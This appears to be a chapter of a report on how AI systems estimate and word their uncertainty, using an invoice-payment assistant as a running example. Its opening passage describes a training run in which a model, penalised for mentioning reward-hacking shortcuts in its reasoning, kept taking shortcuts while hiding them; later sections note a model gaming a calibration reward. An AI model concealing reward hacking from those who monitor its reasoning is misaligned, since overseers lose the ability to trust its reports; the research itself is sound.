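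Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case of this. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score through a shortcut) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Words about such shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common, according to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

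If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, for example from 100 to 126, then the number the model did not mention grew from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

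At the end, almost two thirds of the model's shortcuts still appeared in its reasoning, so the reasoning remained useful evidence. But when no shortcut appeared, that was now much weaker evidence that the model had taken none. An assistant should therefore rely on the software's log when it describes its process, such as which files it opened, just as it should for the details of a failed search.

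### Sources, assumptions and judgements

US intelligence agencies have a written rule for separating what an analyst knows from what the analyst concludes. After the agencies produced a faulty estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes in 2002, Congress responded with a 2004 law requiring standards for analysis (McMahon, 2024, *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*). The current standards are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies.

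The directive requires analysts to distinguish three kinds of statement. Underlying information comes from the sources. Assumptions are suppositions that frame or support an argument. Judgements are conclusions that analysts draw from the information, their analysis and the assumptions. Analysts should state an assumption explicitly when the argument depends on it or when it bridges an important gap in the information. They should also explain what would follow if it proved wrong and, where appropriate, name signs that would change the judgement. (The directive's fixed terms for probability belong to "Wording a limit so that readers use it".)

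McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, uses an invented surveillance report to apply this to AI tools. The observers recorded that a suspect drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over. A summary saying that he drove "evasively" would replace these facts with an interpretation. McMahon wants the tool to list the facts first, then suggest that they may indicate counter-surveillance and cite a source for what counter-surveillance looks like. If a later report showed that somebody else was driving, the tool should revise its conclusion. McMahon expects that AI tools may be able to meet the standard, but he proposes an experiment rather than reporting one.

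The main difficulty in applying the rule to a model is that the model can label its own conclusion as a "source". Checking each claim can test those labels, within the error rates above. The directive also warns analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong, so an assistant that only lists documents would not meet it either.

Following the directive, the assistant could rewrite its paragraph about the brackets like this:

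> According to the invoice, Tarnbrook dispatched 400 brackets on 24 November and is charging £2,640 including VAT. The 2025 price list gives £2,400 for that quantity. I am assuming that this list still applies, so Tarnbrook has overcharged us by £240. If we have agreed a new price since then, there may be no overcharge. I found no document that explains the difference and nothing to show that the brackets arrived. A signed delivery note would confirm that they did.

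## Estimating confidence, and why models guess

The assistant should recommend payment, ask for a document or hold the money back depending partly on how likely its conclusion is to be right. Developers can estimate that likelihood from the model's token probabilities, agreement among its repeated answers, a confidence figure it generates, or its internal state.

### Token probabilities

Token probabilities cost almost nothing, because the model computes them anyway. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it:

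P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a six-token answer scores 74% and a 60-token answer 5%, though the longer one may be just as true. Averaging over the tokens mostly corrects for length, but not for wording. A model that has learned that Tarnbrook allows 30 days for payment may still split its probability among "30 days", "thirty days" and "net 30".

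Wording matters much less on multiple-choice questions, where each option is a single letter. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models were reasonably well calibrated on such questions. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) explains that learning to predict the next token pushes a model towards calibration, but that later training to avoid falsehoods should undo this. Some companies also don't show customers the token probabilities.

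### Agreement among repeated answers

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed a way around the wording problem in 2023, called semantic entropy. The system asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. A second program groups the answers that mean the same thing, usually by testing whether each entails the other. The system then computes

H = −Σ p(g) log2 p(g)

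where *p(g)* is the share of answers in group *g*, and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose the model answers the question about payment terms ten times in ten different wordings, all meaning 30 days. Treating each wording as a separate answer would give an entropy of 3.3, which looks like complete confusion. Grouped by meaning, the answers give an entropy of 0. If seven answers mean 30 days, two mean 60 and one means 14, the entropy is about 1.2.

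Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and comparing them adds more. The method also can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. In Shrestha's test of product matching, the model repeated its answer on 99% of pairs, including ones it got wrong.

Kalai and colleagues tested a version that takes less compute. The model answered each question twice and then checked whether its two answers agreed, and the system abstained if they didn't. They used the 4,326 short factual questions in a test called SimpleQA. The table's figures for wrong answers are calculated from the scores they reported and are accurate to within about a point.

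| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, and every model lost some right answers too.

### Stated confidence and internal states

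Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage takes one extra line of output and works with any model, but the figures are often much too high. According to Kalai and colleagues, in mid-2025 most models had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and none got 30% of them right. More accurate models have less room for overconfidence. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 got 68% right on a revised version of the exam. Even if it claimed to be certain of every answer, its average confidence would exceed its accuracy by only 32 points.

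To read a model's internal states, a developer trains a small classifier on examples with known answers, and it learns which internal patterns tend to accompany errors. One component of RINSE, the program from "Missing sources", uses this method to judge whether evidence is sufficient. The trained classifier is fast, but the developer needs access to the model's internals and a set of labelled examples, and has to train a new classifier for each new model. A classifier trained on one kind of question may also fail on another.

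### Asking about one fact at a time

A single confidence percentage for a whole answer can hide one weak fact among several strong ones. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) tests a method called Chain-of-Self-Questioning, in which the model rates its confidence in each fact separately. The model first lists the information it would need, without answering. For each item, it then states the factual claim it would rely on and scores its confidence in that claim from 0 to 100. Software compares the scores with a threshold, and the model either answers using the claims that passed or abstains.

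The method has three versions:

- The *grounded* version averages all the scores.
- The *critical* version has the model mark the facts without which no correct answer is possible, and uses only those.
- The *adaptive* version requires a high enough average overall, an average of at least 65 on the critical facts, and at least 40 on the weakest critical fact. It also checks the finished answer for contradictions.

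The average in the grounded version can mislead. If an answer needs four facts and the model scores them 100, 100, 100 and 60, the average is 90 and the answer passes a threshold of 90, but it is no more reliable than the fact that scored 60.

Şenol gave 11 models the 817 multiple-choice questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. With ordinary step-by-step prompting and no option to decline, the models got 13.1% wrong on average. The grounded version with a threshold of 90 cut that to 8.9%, and the models answered 87.6% of the questions. Accuracy on the questions they answered rose from 86.9% to 89.7%. On 300 open questions from a second test, five models' share of wrong answers fell from 41.2% to 27.4%, and they answered 83% of the questions.

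On average, a model abstained on about 100 of the 817 questions. Its ordinary answer was wrong on 31% of those, so the method did better than chance, which would have given about 13%. The model would have got the other 69% right. The method therefore gave up roughly two right answers for every wrong one it prevented, so it is worth using only where a wrong answer does more than about twice as much harm as a right answer does good.

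The comparison also doesn't show how much the list of facts contributes. None of the ordinary prompts on TruthfulQA allowed a plain "I don't know". Allowing it might have given some of the same benefit with a single call, whereas Chain-of-Self-Questioning needs a separate call for each fact, so a question with four facts takes six calls in total. Without the method, eight of the 11 models scored between 89.0% and 89.2% on the test, though they ranged from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet. Models of such different ability shouldn't score almost the same, so something in the questions or the answer key may be limiting the scores.

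### Coverage and selective risk

Şenol's results show why two figures are necessary. *Coverage* is the share of cases that a system handles itself. *Selective risk* is its average loss on those cases, which is simply the share of its answers that are wrong if every error counts as 1:

coverage = answers given / all questions

selective risk = wrong answers / answers given

Some reports divide wrong answers by all questions instead, which gives a lower figure. In Şenol's main test, this figure was 8.9%, while the selective risk was 10.3%.

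Suppose a system ranks ten answers by confidence (the figures are invented):

| Confidence | 99% | 98% | 97% | 96% | 95% | 94% | 93% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The threshold determines both figures:

| Answer if confidence is at least | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
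|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 95% | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 93% | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 90% | 100% | 4 | 40% |

Answering more questions usually raises the risk, but not always. Here, lowering the threshold from 95% to 93% adds two right answers, and the risk falls. ("How the level of risk sets the response" covers choosing a threshold from the costs.)

### Good ranking with bad calibration

The ten scores rank the answers well. There are 24 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer has the higher score in 22 of them. This share, 92%, is called AUROC, a common measure of ranking for which chance is 50%. But the scores are badly calibrated. They average 94.5%, while only 60% of the answers are right. Somebody who took the scores literally and accepted everything above 89% would accept all ten answers, including four wrong ones.

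A company can still use such scores if it has enough past cases with known results. It can find the threshold that gave an acceptable risk on those cases, or replace each score with the share of past answers with similar scores that proved right. Neither step changes the order of the answers. A system that gives every answer the same calibrated score is harder to fix, because its scores can't be used to rank the answers.

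*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) includes an example of each failure. Before training, a model got 9% of questions right. Its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.77, but was 51 points too high on average. Training with a purely logarithmic reward for accurate confidence cut the calibration error to 0.5 points, but accuracy fell to zero. Evidently the easiest way to earn that reward was to give wrong answers and state almost no confidence in them. Kalai and colleagues had described this possibility in theory, as a reason not to use calibration error to measure hallucination (the confident statement of plausible falsehoods). Two modified logarithmic rewards did better, with accuracy of 18% and 20% and calibration errors of about 15 points.

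### Why guessing pays

A model that can rank its answers may still guess when it should abstain, and one explanation is how tests are scored. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a blank. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, it scores *p* points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so guessing gives the higher average score whenever *p* is above zero.

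Now suppose that an error costs t/(1 − t) points, where *t* is a number between 0 and 1. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering scores better than abstaining when this is positive. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So a penalty of 1 makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. Some prompts in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) stated a penalty of 100 points for an error, which implies a threshold of 99%. Giving *t* points for a blank and nothing for an error sets the same threshold.

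Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this result in the second half of a longer argument. The first half explains why a model would produce falsehoods even if its training text had none. A model that assigns probabilities to statements can also serve as a test of which statements are valid, by treating the probable ones as valid. If it can't tell valid statements from false ones, it will also produce false ones:

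error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements / false statements) − δ

The misclassification rate comes from a test in which half the statements are valid and half are false. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration and should be small after the first stage of training. The middle term is also small for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

No pattern in the text lets a model work out a birthday it has never seen. Alan Turing devised a standard way to estimate how much a sample has missed, which is to take the share of facts that appear in it exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage. The capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

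Later training should teach the model to say "I don't know" about the rest. The second half of the argument is that developers choose models and training methods by their scores on popular tests, which reward guessing. Of ten such tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could rate it below an answer with factual errors.

Kalai and colleagues (2026) give an example from SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors. When the prompt said that there was no penalty for guessing, the order reversed, with GPT-5-mini at 21.8% correct and o4-mini at 20.2%.

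They propose that existing tests state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless. Under such rules, the two-answer check described above raised the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero. Without the check, they all scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering.

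### Replies to the scoring argument

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that a language model never chooses between answering and abstaining. The paper argues that the model only computes the next token, so incentives can change its style, but it must still write something. Models do work this way, but "I don't know" is also a series of tokens, and training or instructions can make it more probable. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions under the ordinary prompt and 1.5% when told to guess.

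*The System Hallucination Scale* summarises a proof by Xu and colleagues that hallucination is unavoidable, because no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Both claims can be true if Xu's definition counts any failure to give the true answer as a mismatch, including "I don't know". A model that can't answer every question can still avoid stating falsehoods by abstaining.

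*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate the two by experiment. The GPT-5-mini figures partly separate them. The model's voluntary answers were right 43% of the time. When told to guess, it answered about 62% more of the questions, but only about 9% of these extra answers seem to have been right. It evidently had a usable signal of what it didn't know, and the instruction determined whether it acted on that signal. But the negative scores at high penalties show that the signal is limited, because those models had been told the penalty and still answered too often.

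Human feedback is another possible cause. Developers train models on how people rate the models' replies, and *The System Hallucination Scale* cites evidence that raters prefer replies that agree with them. New scoring rules for tests would not change that. Nobody has yet shown that such rules would lead companies to build models that guess less. The 2026 experiment showed only that the rules would stop penalising one method of reducing errors.

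### Scores on a test that penalises errors

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no deduction for declining to answer. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore 1, and the confidence threshold for answering is 50%.

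When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the first version in November 2025, frontier models scored slightly above zero. The best score was 33 in April 2026, 44 in September and 48 in October. Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 67 by early December. The October revision of the questions lowered scores by 2 points on average, so these figures slightly understate the improvement.

Accuracy alone would give a different ranking. In April, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis's board, at 57%, but came third on net score with 20, so it got about 37% of the questions wrong.

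Fable 5.2 gets 79% right, so it must get about 12% wrong and decline or only partly answer the other 9%. It therefore gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't get right, compared with 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A low rate doesn't prove much by itself, since the lowest in September, 1%, belonged to a model with about a billion parameters. But Fable's 12% matters where errors are serious. If each error lost 9 points instead of 1, the same answers would score 79 − 108 = −29, though Fable might answer fewer questions if the prompt stated that penalty.

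Mainstream rankings have begun to count abstention, though not for much. In the October version of its general index, Artificial Analysis gave 10% of the weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding wrong answers. (Tests of when an agent should hold back from an action come up in "Deferring an action".)

### Training a model with a penalty

Developers can build the same penalty into training. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error −λ, the model does best by answering whenever its confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ). According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), TruthRL sets λ to 1, which gives a threshold of 50%, while Reinforced Hesitation, the method in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trains a separate model for each penalty. Separate models are awkward for a company that wants one assistant for tasks that need different penalties, such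 as suggesting product names and checking bank details. The 2026 paper describes a way to train a single model to follow different confidence targets, and reports competitive calibration with little loss of general ability.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that raising the training reward for "I don't know" reduces both errors and accuracy, though moderate rewards reduce larger models' accuracy relatively little. The GRACE method from "Missing sources" similarly reduced a small model's accuracy on research papers. A report on such training should therefore give the number of right answers lost as well as the number of errors avoided.

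### One score and four gaps

All four kinds of estimate depend on the model and the text it is given. Each can correctly indicate that the assistant has read the account number in Tarnbrook's record properly, but none indicates whether the supplier has since changed banks.

Retrieval can make this problem harder to see. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (*RADE*, 2026) warn that an answer based on a stale document or a badly matched passage can look better grounded because it has citations. Their proposed system separately assesses whether a request needs current evidence, how serious a mistake would be, and whether the system can recognise the limits of its own competence.

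For the bank details, three of the figures from earlier sections combine by multiplication, if they are independent. The assistant has a 99% chance of having read the number correctly. Before anyone confirms the supplier's identity, there is about a 50% chance that the record belongs to the right company. There is a 93% chance that details last checked 14 months ago are still correct:

0.99 × 0.50 × 0.93 ≈ 46%

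The missing purchase order affects whether the company owes the money, not whether the account number is right, so it doesn't belong in this product. The unsupported inference that the goods arrived also affects whether the money is owed. Each needs its own estimate, the first based on how complete the purchasing system is and the second on a check of what the invoice shows.

Even when multiplying the figures is correct, the separate figures are more useful than their product. A score of 46% would be a good reason to hold the payment, but the accounts department could not tell from it that the sender's registration number would remove most of the doubt.

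## Wording a limit so that readers use it

Many AI products print a line such as "AI can make mistakes. Please check important information" under every answer. The line would be just as true of an invoice with no gaps, and it gives the accounts department nothing in particular to check. A useful statement of a limit has four parts: what is missing or doubtful, which part of the conclusion depends on it, how much it could change the answer, and what would settle it. For the Tarnbrook invoice, they look like this:

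| Missing or doubtful | What depends on it | How much it could change | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the sender is the approved supplier | Whether the money reaches the right company | All £2,640 | A call to the phone number in the supplier's record |
| Whether the bank details are current | Whether the money reaches the right company | All £2,640 | The same call |
| Purchase order | Whether the company owes the money | All £2,640 | The person who ordered the brackets |
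| Proof of delivery | Whether the company owes the money yet | All £2,640 | A signed delivery note |
| Whether the 2025 price list still applies | The amount owed | £240 | The latest agreed price |

To fill in the third column, the assistant can work out its answer twice, once assuming that the doubtful item is right and once assuming that it is wrong. If the answer is the same both times, the limit probably doesn't belong in the main message. The generic line could then become:

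> I can't yet confirm that this payment of £2,640 would reach the right company. The invoice is from Tarnbrook Fixings Ltd, but our approved supplier is Tarnbrook Fixing Ltd, and staff last checked that supplier's bank details 14 months ago. If the companies are different or the account has changed, we could lose the whole amount. Calling the phone number in our supplier record would settle both points. I also found no purchase order or delivery note, so we may not owe the money. If we do owe it, the price may be £240 too high.

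### What readers do with a hedge

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of wording a hedge on 404 people in the United States. Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers attributed to a fictional search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot and selected them so that half were wrong. For two of those three groups, half the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

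| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges reduced participants' agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. The effects of impersonal hedges were smaller and not statistically significant, perhaps because readers of "it's not clear" more often blamed the question or conflicting sources than the system. Even with first-person hedges, participants did much worse on questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

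The researchers placed the hedges at random, so the hedges carried no information about which answers were right. Within the first-person group, accuracy was 75.7% on hedged answers and 73.6% on the others, not a clear difference. The gain over the group without hedges therefore seems to come from greater caution in general, which helps when half the answers are wrong. In an exploratory comparison, a first-person hedge raised accuracy by about 8 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3 or 4 points when the AI was right. At those rates, random hedges would lower accuracy overall once the AI was right more than roughly 70% of the time. That may be why results conflict. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate.

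### What readers infer from an explanation

When an answer has no hedge, people have to judge it by its explanation, and they do this poorly. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 participants each read a language model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Given one right and one wrong answer, the models' token probabilities ranked the right one higher 75% to 78% of the time. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations ranked it higher 59% to 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. On the multiple-choice questions, they greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

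In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanations. Participants' confidence closely followed these words. It also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. They ranked right answers above wrong ones 54% of the time with long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) and 57% of the time with a bare nine-word statement. So a paragraph of reasoning after a warning can partly reverse the warning's effect on readers' confidence.

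Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" when its confidence was low. For these responses, participants' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy, and they ranked answers better. This was a simulation with existing responses, so it shows what matched wording could do but did not test it in use.

However, matching the words did not help participants choose better answers of their own. They picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39%. They could see that an answer was doubtful but had nothing better to replace it with. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web, and those in the first-person group reported doing so for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. This is why the fourth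 part of a limit statement matters. Someone who learns only that the bank details are doubtful may pay anyway. Including a phone number lets them check the details first.

### Matching the words to the model's confidence

Researchers call a model's wording *faithful* if it sounds as sure as the model is. *MetaFaith* (2025) uses the sentence "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", which makes two statements, the second less firmly. For each statement, one score from 0 to 1 measures how certain it sounds, and another measures the model's confidence. Then

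faithfulness = 1 − average gap between the two scores

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) measures a model's confidence by how often its repeated answers agree, much like semantic entropy. Another language model scores how certain the wording sounds. Suppose the assistant writes that Tarnbrook's payment terms are 30 days and that the sender is possibly an approved supplier. The wording of the first statement scores 1.0 for certainty, but only seven of ten repeated answers agreed with it, so the model's confidence is 0.7. The wording of the second scores 0.4, and the model's confidence is 0.5. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.1, and faithfulness is 1 minus their average, or 0.8.

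A model that is confident about nearly everything could score well here by never hedging. Yona and colleagues therefore proposed in 2024 to average the score over evenly spaced levels of confidence. A model that never hedges then scores 0.5, and perfect matching scores 1. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust*, the leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, so their wording follows their confidence only weakly. The scale is a little generous, because a model that used the same middling phrase for every statement would score 0.75. Developers should therefore also check that firmer wording goes with higher confidence.

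Models that reason at length need a modified measure. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) scores the steps of the reasoning separately. It also sets the confidence levels from the range each model uses, because these models' confidence often stays within a narrow range, which leaves many fixed levels almost empty.

Developers can improve the match in several ways. *MetaFaith* uses instructions in the prompt. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trains a model on its own answers, with hedges added to reflect how consistently it gave them. Ordinary software could also choose the phrase from a measured probability, as in Steyvers and colleagues' simulation, where two thresholds separate the three phrases. To find phrases that people read as intended, developers can draw on *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty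 Like Human?* (2025), in which a model wrote 50 versions of each answer, ranging from highly confident to a refusal, and people annotated them.

An answer whose wording faithfully matches the model's confidence can still be wrong, because a model that repeats the same wrong answer is faithful if it sounds certain. The wording also has to reflect the four gaps, which the model's confidence doesn't account for.

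### Numbers, ranges and words such as "likely"

In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for it, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. They had all agreed to the sentence, but their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Readers also react differently to phrases that look interchangeable. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different openings. They did so 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's", 84% after "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The published figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be chance. The difference between "pretty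 sure" and "pretty confident" is less likely to be chance, and a model that alternates between them for variety will change how often readers rely on its answers.

Some organisations deal with this by giving each word a fixed range. The table compares the scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, with the one in ICD 203, the US intelligence directive.

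| Term | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

Intelligence analysts call a 60% chance "likely", while climate scientists call it "about as likely as not". An AI system trained on text from both fields has no single meaning for these terms, so its developer has to choose a scale and show it to readers.

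Probability words need their numerical ranges beside them, not just in an appendix. In 2014, David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's probability terms on people in 24 countries and found that readers took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the range next to the word, as in "likely (66–100%)", brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

Kim and colleagues point out that people, including experts, often misread probabilities and error bars, while words feel more natural. Readers may also assume that a precise number was measured. The 93% chance that Tarnbrook's bank details are still right depends on an estimate that 6% of suppliers change accounts each year. If the company knows only that the rate is between 3% and 10%, the assistant should give a range, from 88% to 97%. If the company has no idea of the rate, the assistant should give the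 date of the last check and no percentage.

Both scales also separate the probability of an event from the quality of the evidence for it. ICD 203 forbids analysts to put "high confidence" and "likely" in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. A reader of the invoice explanation needs two separate statements, "It is likely that the goods arrived" and "I have little evidence either way."

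### Trust, and warnings on every answer

Common objections are that warnings make people distrust a good system, or that people stop noticing them. The second objection is sound when every answer carries a warning, because the warnings can't help anyone tell good answers from bad. In an invented example, a system is right 80% of the time. If it puts a warning on every answer, each answer still has a 20% chance of being wrong. If it instead warns on 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, an answer with a warning has a 60% chance of being wrong and one without has a 10% chance. Only one answer in five would carry a warning, and each warning would be worth acting on.

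The evidence on trust is more mixed. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges lowered participants' wish to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, and one participant complained that it was "very non-committal". Ratings of its trustworthiness barely changed, from 3.90 to 3.86, and impersonal hedges did not reduce either score. Half of the system's answers were wrong, so a weaker wish to use it was reasonable, though a commercial developer may still see that as a drawback.

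Being specific seems to reduce that loss of trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments in 2020 with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, in which readers saw figures with and without a statement of uncertainty. Trust in the figures and their source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. Kim and colleagues also cite an experiment with a music recommender in which accurate signals of confidence increased trust the most, without encouraging people to rely on it too much. Neither study tested a full four-part statement, so a company should try its wording on its own staff. Microsoft likewise warns in its design guidance, using first-person hedges as an example, that measures against over-reliance can backfire and need testing with real users.

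### Where to put the limit

Anything that could change the reader's decision should be in the opening lines, because many readers go no further. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study opened a linked source for only about a third of the answers. One wrote that if a link's title agreed with the AI's answer, "then I assumed it was the right answer". *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites similar evidence that citations can increase trust even when they give weak support.

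Marking doubtful spots inside the text can mislead readers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marks on single words, on relations within an answer and on the answer as a whole. Marks on single words made people agree with the AI more often, and the paper suggests that they can do this without helping people find errors. Marks on relations led people to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they treated the marks as a substitute for checking. In the invoice example, the AI could usefully highlight the one letter that differs between the two names, but it should still advise the reader to phone the supplier.

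Long answers need to state their limits both in an opening summary and beside the items affected. *U-Lens* (2026) divides the reader's work into locating the uncertainty, evaluating it and responding to it. A report on 50 invoices could open with the three that somebody should check, repeat each limit beside the invoice it affects, and keep the search logs behind a link.

Layers also suit readers with different expertise. A payments clerk needs to know that the money might go to the wrong company and which number to call. A purchasing manager may want the assumption about the price list, because she can judge it at once. An auditor will want the times, search terms and field-by-field comparison, which would only make the message longer for the clerk and, if Steyvers and colleagues' result carries over, more convincing than it should be. The opening lines should still be the same for everyone,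 so that the clerk and the manager are not acting on different accounts of the risk. (How reviewers can come to rely too much on a system is a matter for "Sending a case to a person".)

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, came out in 2024. It ranked a confident right answer best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By that ranking, needlessly hedging a right answer makes it worse, but a confident error is worse still. OpenAI (2025) listed expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's mistakes. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules from an earlier version. In that list, "Express uncertainty" is a guideline, a default that context can override, and "Do not lie" ranks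 a level higher.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that the rules are organised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of these, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of, and that OpenAI dropped most of its detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

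Anthropic's rules for its Claude models treat both overconfidence and needless caution as faults. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask the model to acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge "when relevant" and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, which is close to the definition of faithful wording. They list "excessive warnings, disclaimers, or caveats that aren't necessary or useful" among the things that make a model annoying and less helpful. They also count deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy, and technically true statements that create a false impression, as breaches of honesty. "Bank details verified" creates a false impression when the last check was 14 months ago.

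Neither document is evidence of how the models behave. OpenAI acknowledges that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026), and Anthropic admits something similar about Claude. The faithfulness scores of 0.5 to 0.7 suggest that the models still fall well short of the documents on this point.

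## How the level of risk sets the response

An AI system that has clearly stated what it doesn't know about an invoice must still decide whether to pay it, ask the supplier a question or pass the case to a person. The decision depends on how likely a mistake is, how much harm it would do, and what it would take to avoid it.

### Chow's rule

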